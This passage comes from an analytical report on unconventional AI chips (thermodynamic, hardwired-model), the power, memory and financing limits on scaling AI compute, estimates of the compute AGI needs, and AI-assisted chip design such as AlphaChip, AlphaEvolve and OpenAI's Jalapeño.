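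A single large network does this poorly. Each pattern it has learned is like a valley in a landscape, and random changes must carry the network over the hills between them. The chance of crossing a hill of height $\Delta E$ is about $e^{-\Delta E}$, or about 1 in 150 for a height of 5 and 1 in 500 million for a height of 20. The hills tend to get higher as the network fits complicated data better.

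Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, get around this by chaining up to eight small networks. Each removes only part of the noise from an image, so its landscape stays fairly smooth. Most of the team works at Extropic, a start-up that makes thermodynamic chips. They calculate the energy per image as

$$E = T\,K\,L^2\,E_{\text{cell}},$$

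where $T$ is the number of networks in the chain, $K$ the number of rounds of updates in each, $L^2$ the number of p-bits and $E_{\text{cell}}$ the energy of one update. With 8 networks, 250 rounds, 4,900 p-bits and 2 femtojoules per update, an image takes about 20 nanojoules. The team estimates that a GPU needs about 10,000 times as much for images of the same quality.

To get this figure, the team took hardware measurements only of the circuit that produces random bits. They simulated the networks on GPUs and used physical models to estimate the energy use of the other circuits. The comparison is generous to the GPU, since it assumes the manufacturer's listed efficiency. But the task, generating tiny black-and-white pictures of clothes, is very easy by current standards.

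For small colour photographs, Jelinčič and colleagues needed a neural network to translate between images and p-bits. This network was about a tenth the size of a conventional image generator of the same quality. They estimated a roughly tenfold total energy saving, down from 10,000-fold, because the neural network still used most of the energy. They call this a first attempt and suggest training the neural network and the p-bit model together.

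Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced Z1, a chip with 269,568 p-bits that draws less than a watt. The company had sent the design to the factory and planned early access for customers in 2027. It had already shipped dozens of desktop machines based on an earlier test chip, X0, which has only a handful of probabilistic circuits.

In September 2026 Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) described how Z1 might run a small model similar to a transformer. Z1 would do the sparse multiplications, and a conventional programmable chip beside it would do most of the rest. The projections are a good illustration of the difference between device gains and system gains:

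| Share of its peak the H100 reaches | Gain for the layers on Z1 alone | Gain with the helper chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,680× | 139× |
| 50% | 935× | 28× |
| 100% | 468× | 14× |

Z1 would use 8.7 nanojoules per token and the helper chip 286, or 97% of the total. These figures exclude the model's last layer, which chooses the next token. Running that layer on the helper chip would raise the total to about 136,000 nanojoules, some 460 times as much. If the model had GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an H100 running at 10% of its peak would need around 130,000 nanojoules for the whole model, so the advantage over the H100 would disappear. A more efficient chip could run the last layer, as Extropic suggests, but the energy saving would then depend partly on that chip.

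The choice of model also favours Z1. Each p-bit connects to only 16 others, and Extropic uses four p-bits for each input value, so each output can depend on only four inputs. The H100 in the comparison multiplies full matrices in which more than 99% of the weights are zero. Extropic's own experiments suggest that models without this restriction learn more from each operation, so a fairer comparison would be with the most efficient ordinary model of the same accuracy.

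Z1 also has to average repeated samples to get a number more precise than a single sample gives, and each additional bit of precision takes four times as many samples. The projection allows 32 samples per layer. Each Z1 sample uses 13 femtojoules, compared with 2 femtojoules in the 2025 paper. Using the higher figure in that paper would cut the 10,000-fold gain to about 1,500-fold.

Some other large claims also rest on simulations. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026), which introduces Extropic's compiler, cites simulations of tasks that use a ten-thousandth to a millionth of the energy a GPU would, and runs all its own demonstrations in software. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (Whitelam, 2025) simulates a machine whose natural motion turns noise into handwritten digits. Normal Computing, another start-up, announced savings of up to 1,000-fold on selected workloads when it sent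 its CN101 chip to be made, so the figure was a target.

The best measured results from a large machine are more modest. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes a system that searches for good solutions to optimisation problems. It joins 18 chips, according to the project's page at UC Santa Barbara. With a million p-bits, it reached the target 17 to 25 times faster than a GPU and used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy, which implies that it draws nearly five times the GPU's power. The machine is a prototype, and the paper doesn't treat its results as the limit for a dedicated probabilistic chip, but the measured savings are far smaller than the simulated ones.

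A first test for Z1 would be to generate the 2025 paper's clothing images on the real chip and measure the electricity it draws from the socket. Competing with accelerators on language would take much more, because Z1T's network has the dimensions of an ordinary model with about 12 million parameters, a tenth as many as the smallest GPT-2.

### Chips with one model built in

Model-specific chips use ordinary digital technology but can run only one model. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds a model's weights into the chip's wiring, next to the circuits that use them, so the weights never have to travel from memory. Its first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The chip measures 815 square millimetres and has 53 billion transistors.

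Taalas measured more than 17,000 tokens per second for a single user on its HC1 chip. A GB300 with 4-bit weights couldn't exceed 2,000, because it must read 4 gigabytes per token at 8 terabytes per second. HC1 is therefore far faster for one user than any GPU working alone. This result comes from a complete language model running on a real chip, unlike the largest claims for analogue and thermodynamic chips.

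The energy saving is less impressive. Taalas lists a 2.5-kilowatt server, and if ten chips shared that power, each token would take about 15 millijoules. A GB300 running at 10% of its 4-bit peak would use about the same, but it would have to serve many users at once, and each would get replies much more slowly. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) repeats Taalas's more favourable comparison with a Cerebras chip, in which the Taalas chip uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build.

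Some of HC1's speed comes from compressing the model, which lowers its quality. Willison (2026) notes in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the chip stores its parameters in 3 and 6 bits, and that Taalas plans to use 4 bits in the next generation. Users can change the length of text the model handles and add low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust its behaviour, but they can't replace the model with a better one.

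That restriction is costly because models date so quickly. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 19 months before Taalas introduced the chip. kaitchup, in *Taalas HC1*, puts the cost of running it at $0.0075 per million tokens, 13 times less than Cerebras charged for the same model. But the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, as *The Price of Progress* found. If $r$ is that factor, a 13-fold advantage lasts

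$$t = \frac{\ln 13}{\ln r}\ \text{years},$$

or 13 to 19 months after the model's release. By this estimate, Llama 3.1's advantage had run out by the time HC1 appeared. A newer model with the same ability could run on ordinary hardware for about the same price.

Faster production would help a lot. Making a chip for a new model takes about two months, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a Russian news report. A company that started on the day a model was released could sell the chip for roughly 11 to 17 months before losing its price advantage. Customers who care mainly about speed might keep using the chip longer.

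Model size is the other obstacle. At HC1's density, DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, would need 84 chips, and Kimi K3 would need 350. The owner would have to replace them all to change models. Denser storage would reduce the number of chips. Based on a simulation of a multi-chip system, Taalas has estimated that DeepSeek R1 would run at about 12,000 tokens per second, at 7.6 cents per million tokens.

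AMD, which makes GPUs that compete with Nvidia's, completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for up to $2.9 billion, including $1.4 billion in conditional payments. Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities* reports that AMD plans to combine Taalas' technology with its own GPUs. AMD hasn't said which products will use it or when they will go on sale.

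Combining hardwired chips with GPUs makes sense because the GPUs can still run new models and handle training. One possible use is speculative decoding, in which a small hardwired model drafts tokens and a large model on GPUs checks them. The small model could be a year old without making the answers worse, since the large one would reject its mistakes, but if the two often disagreed, the rejected drafts would waste time.

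### What each approach still has to show

The largest model run with any of these approaches has 8 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Scaling up will add networks, memory and control circuits, which have already offset most of the gains in smaller systems.

| Approach | Largest model and type of evidence | Result needed to compete with a current accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue in-memory | 45 million weights on chips; GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in simulation | A chip that runs every layer of a large model and has room for many users' caches |
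| Photonic | BERT and ResNet, measured on a chip | Better efficiency than Rubin, counting all conversions and memory reads |
| Neuromorphic | 370 million parameters, preliminary results for Loihi 2 | Less energy per token than a GPU with a full batch |
| Thermodynamic | About 12 million parameters, company projection | A useful language model on a real Z1 system, including its last layer |
| Model-specific | 8 billion parameters, measured by the company | A leading model on sale within a few months of its release |

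## Whether enough hardware can be built and powered for AGI

No unconventional chip is ready to train a leading model, so for the next few years AI developers who want more compute will have to build and power more digital chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and that a company can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. Estimates of how much compute AGI needs differ by many orders of magnitude, so it is unclear whether this pace is enough.

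### What the largest data centre could train

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI. It has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning as much computing capacity as 1.5 million Nvidia H100s. Each H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP/s. If a training run had the whole site for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) at 30% utilisation, it would get

$$1.5 \times 10^{6} \times 10^{15} \times 0.3 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 4 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

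That is three times the estimate for a leading 2026 model and eight times the figure for Grok 4. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates the same total for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, assuming it has 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips.

Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough to perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. This would fall short of the recent trend. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and two more doublings by January 2028 would bring it to 6 million H100-equivalents.

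*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 50 times the example above, would probably be feasible by 2030. If chip supply were the only limit, Epoch AI's central estimate was 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A single site could manage a run of 2 × 10²⁹ by early 2030 if the record for computing capacity at one site kept doubling every seven months. The record for a site's electrical power has doubled every ten months, and at that rate the site would draw about 16 gigawatts by then.

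### What a doubling of efficiency adds

If Colossus 2 couldn't get any more electricity, but SpaceXAI replaced its chips with ones that do twice as many operations per joule, the same 100 days would give 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That doubling equals about five months of growth in training compute at the recent pace. According to OpenAI's 2020 finding, it would lower a language model's loss by about 3.4%.

To get the full doubling, engineers have to improve more than the GPUs, which take only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, networking, cooling and power conversion. If the GPUs became twice as efficient and everything else used as much energy per operation as before, the site's computing capacity would grow by a factor of only

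$$\frac{1}{0.4/2 + 0.6} = 1.25.$$

Computing capacity at the largest sites has doubled every seven months and power every ten, which implies that these sites do about 43% more computing per watt each year. That is close to the 40% improvement for chips alone, so the rest of the equipment has kept up so far.

### Electricity

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is about 3% of the world's electricity and an average of 108 gigawatts. The agency expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030.

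Unless that projection is much too low, growth in chip sales will slow well before 2030. AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, and the world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year, so the chips added that year probably needed 15 to 20 gigawatts. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves 40% a year, the power needed for each year's new chips will grow about 1.8-fold annually. The chips sold in 2030 alone would then need roughly 270 to 360 gigawatts, about three times the average power the IEA projects for all the world's data centres. The IEA thinks shortages have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but sees room for faster growth after 2030.

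The more immediate problem is connecting to the grid. Works in Progress reports that the median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Large transformers take two to four years to arrive, and waits for gas turbines are approaching seven years, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. A company that can build a gigawatt site in two years has a strong reason to generate its own power instead. Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site generating capacity in the first part of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis (2026).

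Forecasts of on-site power vary a lot. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, while SemiAnalysis projects more than 40 gigawatts of on-site power of all kinds at American data centres by 2028. In Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*, Tim Hade of Voltus calls SemiAnalysis's timeline a fantasy and expects data centres to adjust their electricity use to the needs of the grid, a kind of flexibility that Voltus sells. Satellite images support the lower forecasts, since they show that only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects the IEA tracks had begun clearing land or building. On-site gas also needs spare capacity, so a site that uses one gigawatt must install 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generation.

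Epoch AI argued in its December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. A rough calculation supports this. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion to build. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $0.9 billion a year, or $4.4 billion over five years. If generating power on site doubled the price of electricity, the project's total five-year cost would rise by only 8%. AI companies can therefore outbid most other buyers and pay for equipment that would be too expensive for an ordinary power company. Turbine factories take time to expand even with more money, but AI companies have many ways around a slow grid. Google, for example, is installing 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines derived from aircraft engines at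 one campus and 900 megawatts of fuel cells in Wyoming.

### Memory, packaging and chip factories

Companies have fewer ways around a shortage of chip components. An accelerator needs logic (the silicon that does the arithmetic), high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to join the two. TSMC's version, CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a base with very fine wiring.

Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The four companies could get more logic by outbidding phone makers. They already bought nearly all the HBM and packaging, so they couldn't get much more until suppliers added capacity.

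TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

Memory production is harder to expand. AI orders and multiyear contracts take up about half of memory makers' available capacity, according to a December forecast by the market research firm IDC, reported in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, average prices rose 47% for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, and 63% for flash memory. IDC expects supply to stay tight throughout 2027, with no relief before the second half of 2028. Some cloud companies have secured memory through 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026).

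HBM and ordinary DRAM are made in the same factories, so AI companies can still take memory from other buyers. IDC expects phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, mainly because of the memory shortage. But if existing AI orders already take up half of the capacity, taking the other half would only double AI's supply, and further growth would depend on new factories.

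A memory shortage restricts inference more than training. Rubin does much more arithmetic than the GB300 with no more HBM, so a fixed supply of memory can now support more training compute, but it can't hold many more of the key-value caches that AI agents need.

Logic chips are also getting scarcer, because newer accelerators use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes shortages of both 3-nanometre wafers and memory. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and that customers were still asking for more. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading a chip factory takes about two years and building an advanced one takes four to five, so much of this money will not produce chips until 2028 or later.

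### Money

Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to cover the difference.

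Some people in the industry already consider capital the main bottleneck. The Information argues this in its report on a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out computing power. These companies have far less cash than Microsoft or Google, so a shortage of capital would affect them first.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Investors will fund this spending as long as revenue keeps up, but a disappointing year could change their minds much faster than a turbine shortage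 could develop.

### Which shortage comes first

On current evidence, memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the most binding limit on production in late 2025, and IDC's forecast suggests this will not change before the second half of 2028. Memory makers' revenue is on course to grow four- to fivefold in 2026, and buyers probably wouldn't pay such prices for chips they didn't expect to be able to power.

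Electricity can still be the main obstacle at a particular site, especially one that depends on a new grid connection. It could also become a tighter limit than memory everywhere once memory makers expand production. A clear sign of this would be memory prices falling while finished accelerators sat in warehouses. The supply of logic wafers will probably become a tighter limit as AI takes a larger share of TSMC's output, and money will be the main limit if companies try to keep up the present growth into the 2030s.

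### Does efficiency reduce total energy use?

Better chips reduce the energy for each operation, but buyers can respond by doing more operations. Since computing per watt and computing per dollar have improved at about the same rate, Epoch AI finds that the watts that come with each dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly constant. New power demand therefore follows spending. If computing becomes $g$ times cheaper and people respond by buying $g^{\varepsilon}$ times as much of it, both spending and power change by a factor of

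$$g^{\varepsilon - 1}.$$

With $g = 2$, power falls by 29% if $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and rises by 15% if $\varepsilon = 1.2$. Economists call such a rise the Jevons paradox.

Recent history looks more like the second case. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025. Simple questions now take very little energy, but people have taken up agents, video generation and reasoning models, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more per request. Modern Power Systems, covering a report by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, says that the power needed to train a leading model has also grown, more than doubling every year for a decade.

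These figures don't isolate the effect of efficiency, because models also became more useful and people would have wanted more of them anyway. But it is fairly clear that efficiency doesn't reduce total energy use during a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold, so when a company frees capacity by making its chips more efficient, customers are waiting to use it. Efficiency will start to reduce total energy use only if demand slows or a government limits the supply of power.

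### How much compute AGI might need

The best-known estimates come from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her lowest estimate, 10²⁴ FLOP, is based on the computation a human brain does while growing up, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Her highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is based on all the computation animals' nervous systems did throughout evolution.

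Cotra gave most weight to estimates between those two, which assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and use scaling laws to work out how much data it needs. Their results depend heavily on how long the model has to act before it can learn whether it did well. Suppose the network uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and needs 10¹³ lessons, a number chosen only for illustration. Training takes 10²⁸ FLOP if each lesson lasts one second, like predicting the next few words, and 10³⁴ FLOP if each lasts a million seconds, like a 12-day research project.

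In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she thought training on short tasks might be enough, and partly because she lowered the bar to AI that can automate AI research.

The next table compares training requirements with Colossus 2. The last column assumes chips at the limit for digital CMOS, about 150 times today's efficiency at 16 bits.

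| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites like Colossus 2, for 100 days | Sites with the same power, at the CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | one site for 37 minutes | one site for 15 seconds |
| 10²⁷ | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| 10³⁰ | 260 | 2 |
| 10³⁴ | 2.6 million | 17,000 |
| 10⁴¹ | 26 trillion | 170 billion |

Developers already have enough hardware for AGI if it takes 10²⁷ FLOP. If it takes 10³⁴ FLOP with present methods, even perfect digital chips wouldn't be enough. Chip efficiency could decide whether AGI can be built mainly if the requirement falls between about 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP.

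The evidence can't yet narrow this down much. Falcon 180B, from 2023, took nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and was far from AGI, so Cotra's lowest estimate could be right only for a learning method that nobody has found. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes notes that for an AI that takes a given amount of compute to run, estimates based on brains imply about seven orders of magnitude less training compute than estimates based on language models. With his figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a brain, 30 years of learning take 10²³ FLOP, while the language-model ratio would give 10³⁰. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap.

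Better algorithms also make the old figures outdated. If training efficiency has improved threefold a year since 2020, a task that took 10³⁰ FLOP then would take about 1.4 × 10²⁷ now, which Colossus 2 could supply in 35 days. This assumes that gains measured on present benchmarks also apply to the abilities AI still needs to reach AGI.

Even if there are enough chips to train an AGI, there may be too few to run it widely. At 30% utilisation, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run six million copies of a system that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that a human-level system would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If so, the same chips could run only 20,000 copies, too few to do much of the world's work. Such an AGI might for some time be available only for the most valuable jobs.

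### When spending can no longer grow

The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in about five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's supply.

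To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with better chips. Merely doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Growth could slow sooner because larger projects take longer. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it, since the developer has to wait for new data centres, then power plants, then chip factories. Investors who want to see results before paying for the next expansion would have to wait too. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

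This slowdown hasn't shown up yet. The estimate assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, but its spending on compute has since grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI had also expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, and now expects the site to be larger than any existing one by January 2028. Across the industry, though, growth in the computing power sold each quarter has fallen from sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further decline, but they are not statistically significant.

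Once spending levels off, better chips will matter much more. The following calculation shows the world's stock of computing power as a multiple of its size when spending levelled off. It assumes that sales grew 2.5-fold a year until then and that no chips wear out.

| Years of flat spending | Chips improve 49% a year per dollar | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9× | 1.6× |
| 3 | 5.2× | 2.8× |
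| 5 | 13× | 4× |
| 10 | 98× | 7× |

The stock grows in both cases because companies keep buying chips. The difference is small at first, but after ten years continued improvement gives 14 times as much computing power. Cheaper computing accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in training compute while budgets were rising rapidly, but it would eventually account for nearly all of it if budgets stayed flat.

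Better chips might not be enough to keep AI progress at its present pace if spending stays flat. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in an earlier study that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in computing. In the table, flat spending with improving chips takes ten years to bring the same 98-fold increase that the present trend would bring in five.

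Chips may also improve more slowly once spending levels off, because Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers pay for research out of revenue, and AI has supplied most of their recent growth. If the annual improvement in computing power per dollar fell from 49% to 20%, ten years of flat spending would give 20 times the computing power instead of 98 times.

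## Whether AI can speed up the improvement of its own hardware

Forecasts that extrapolate from past trends assume that people will keep doing most of the work of improving chips. Chen and colleagues expect AI to change this. They write that using AI to generate, check and simulate hardware could bring it from concept to prototype in months or even weeks instead of years. Automated design is part of their plan for a thousandfold gain in efficiency. Dettmers argues that even a superintelligence would not speed up the development, manufacturing, testing or integration of HBM, which he considers one of the few parts of a GPU that can still get better.

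These claims are mostly about different stages of chip development. Engineers design a chip on computers, where AI can try thousands of alternatives, but a factory then has to make it and somebody has to test it. How much AI can speed up hardware progress depends largely on how much of the total time goes to design rather than to manufacturing and testing.

### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguish three ways in which AI could increase the computing available for further AI research. Each has a different delay:

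- Better software on existing chips. A faster kernel can go into use within days. A better training method usually has to wait for the next large training run, which takes months.
- Better chip designs. OpenAI's first chip will take nearly three and a half years to go from the start of design to high-volume production.
- More chip production. Extra factory capacity takes two to five years.

A short improvement loop can compound many times before a longer one finishes once. If a software loop takes three months and each round adds 10%, the total gain after 41 months is 3.7-fold. A chip loop that takes 41 months would have to deliver that gain in a single round to match it. But kernels can't keep improving at that rate, because no kernel can exceed the limits of the chip it runs on.

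### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Google's AlphaChip arranges the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories, so that the wires between them are short and not too crowded. It places one block at a time, then uses a score for the finished layout to improve its next attempt. In a 2021 paper in Nature, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that the system took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts, who could take months.

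Researchers at UC San Diego tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that a commercial tool from Cadence and simulated annealing, a much older optimisation technique, usually matched or beat it. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells competing tools, also argued that the paper lacked fair baselines and enough data for others to check it. Google's team replied that the San Diego group had used far less computing power and had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip learns from earlier layouts before starting a new one. Nature investigated the paper and did not retract it, but published an addendum.

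Google has used AlphaChip in three generations of TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. Google reports that AlphaChip's layouts needed 3.2% less wire than human ones in the TPU v5e and 6.2% less in the later Trillium. This is good evidence that the tool is useful to Google, but it doesn't settle whether AlphaChip beats the best conventional software, because nobody outside Google can run both on the same TPU blocks. Even if the figures are right, a few percent less wire in some blocks is a small gain. Mirhoseini, who helped build AlphaChip, also co-wrote *AI+HW 2035*, so the paper's optimism about automated design comes partly from people who build it.

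### AlphaEvolve

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that Google's engineers had already optimised, and Google included the change in a forthcoming TPU. According to DeepMind's paper, the conventional design software used later in the process independently found the same saving. The chip would therefore have been just as good without AlphaEvolve, though finding the saving earlier may have spared the engineers some work.

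Its kernels made a clearer difference. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks, which made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster on average than the version Google's experts had tuned. Gemini's whole training time fell by 1%. If $f$ is the share of training time that the kernel had taken,

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 5\%.$$

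The other 95% of the run took as long as before. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32%, again for one particular model and chip.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The strongest example of AI-assisted design in a working chip is Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom and announced in June 2026. Going from the first code describing the chip's logic to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, took nine months. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says this usually takes 18 months to two years.

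AI only partly explains this. The team avoided difficult technologies such as stacked chips and optical links inside the package, and Broadcom handled most of the physical design. Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* (2026) reports that AI helped much less with that stage than with writing the logic. OpenAI's engineers described many of the circuits in XLS, a tool for designing hardware in code close to ordinary software, which language models are good at writing. In *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, describes an even smaller role for AI. He says engineers gave the models components they had already optimised, and the models searched for better settings, which saved weeks.

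Tom's Hardware reports that AI-assisted designs beat human ones by 56% for a 16-bit multiplier, 21% for a circuit that adds up 4-bit products and 10% for a 32-bit adder. It isn't clear whether these figures refer to area, power or speed. The chip's matrix units as a whole became 10% smaller. If they took up 39% of the chip, as arithmetic did on Google's second TPU, the chip would be about 4% smaller.

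Jalapeño performs very well for a first chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 at peak throughput, depending on the model. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) consider Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory, and they found that Jalapeño also beats Rubin's published results per megawatt. However, OpenAI supplied all the numbers for Jalapeño, and the benchmark was easier than real work by AI agents.

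The revised version of Jalapeño does 13.4 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or 19 trillion per joule. That is at the top of Rubin's range, so AI has not yet improved the efficiency of arithmetic beyond what Nvidia achieved. Jalapeño is better evidence that AI lets fewer people design a competitive chip. OpenAI's team averaged fewer than 100 people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). But Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) says the chip isn't designed for training, so OpenAI still needs other companies' chips to create its next models.

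### Writing kernels for a new chip

When the first Jalapeño chips came back from the factory in May 2026, OpenAI used its models to write and test software for them. In about 40 hours, the performance of an attention kernel rose from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit. This 287-fold gain reflects how slow the first version was more than how the models compare with people.

OpenAI also found that AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by its own experts on selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of one open-weight model. The whole model would speed up less unless its other parts improved as much. Together AI's agents gained 28% over hand-written kernels on a Blackwell GPU. OpenAI's larger gain may be due to the hardware, because programmers have had years to learn Nvidia's chips and only a few months with Jalapeño.

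How quickly kernels can be written may matter more than how fast they run. Within two months, OpenAI's team used AI to get three models running well that it had not planned to support. If AI can rewrite most kernels for a new chip in weeks, new designs become useful sooner, and companies have less reason to stay with Nvidia just because its software already works.

### Why the largest claims cover the smallest tasks

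Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens sell most chip-design software, and all three introduced AI agents in 2026. The table gives some of the claims in Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026). All the measurements come from companies that sell or use the tools.

| Task | Claimed gain | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One round of checking a chip's logic | Over 40×, from five weeks to less than a day | Cadence, about work at Nvidia |
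| Going from a specification to checked logic | 2×, or up to 5× in some cases | Synopsys |
| Writing the code for the logic | 10–30% higher productivity | Fujitsu, a Synopsys customer |
| One circuit layout task | 4×, from four weeks to one | The chairman of Empyrean, a Chinese vendor |

The 40-fold gain is for one loop of testing and debugging, in which a simulation quickly shows whether the agent's last change worked. The gain is usually twofold for the whole job of turning a specification into checked logic, which used to take a team four to six months.

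Physical design is harder to speed up. It determines where millions of components and wires go, and a single run of the design software can take days or weeks. An agent that decides instantly what to try next still has to wait for the result. The agent also has to trade speed against power and area, so it often has no simple pass-or-fail result to learn from.

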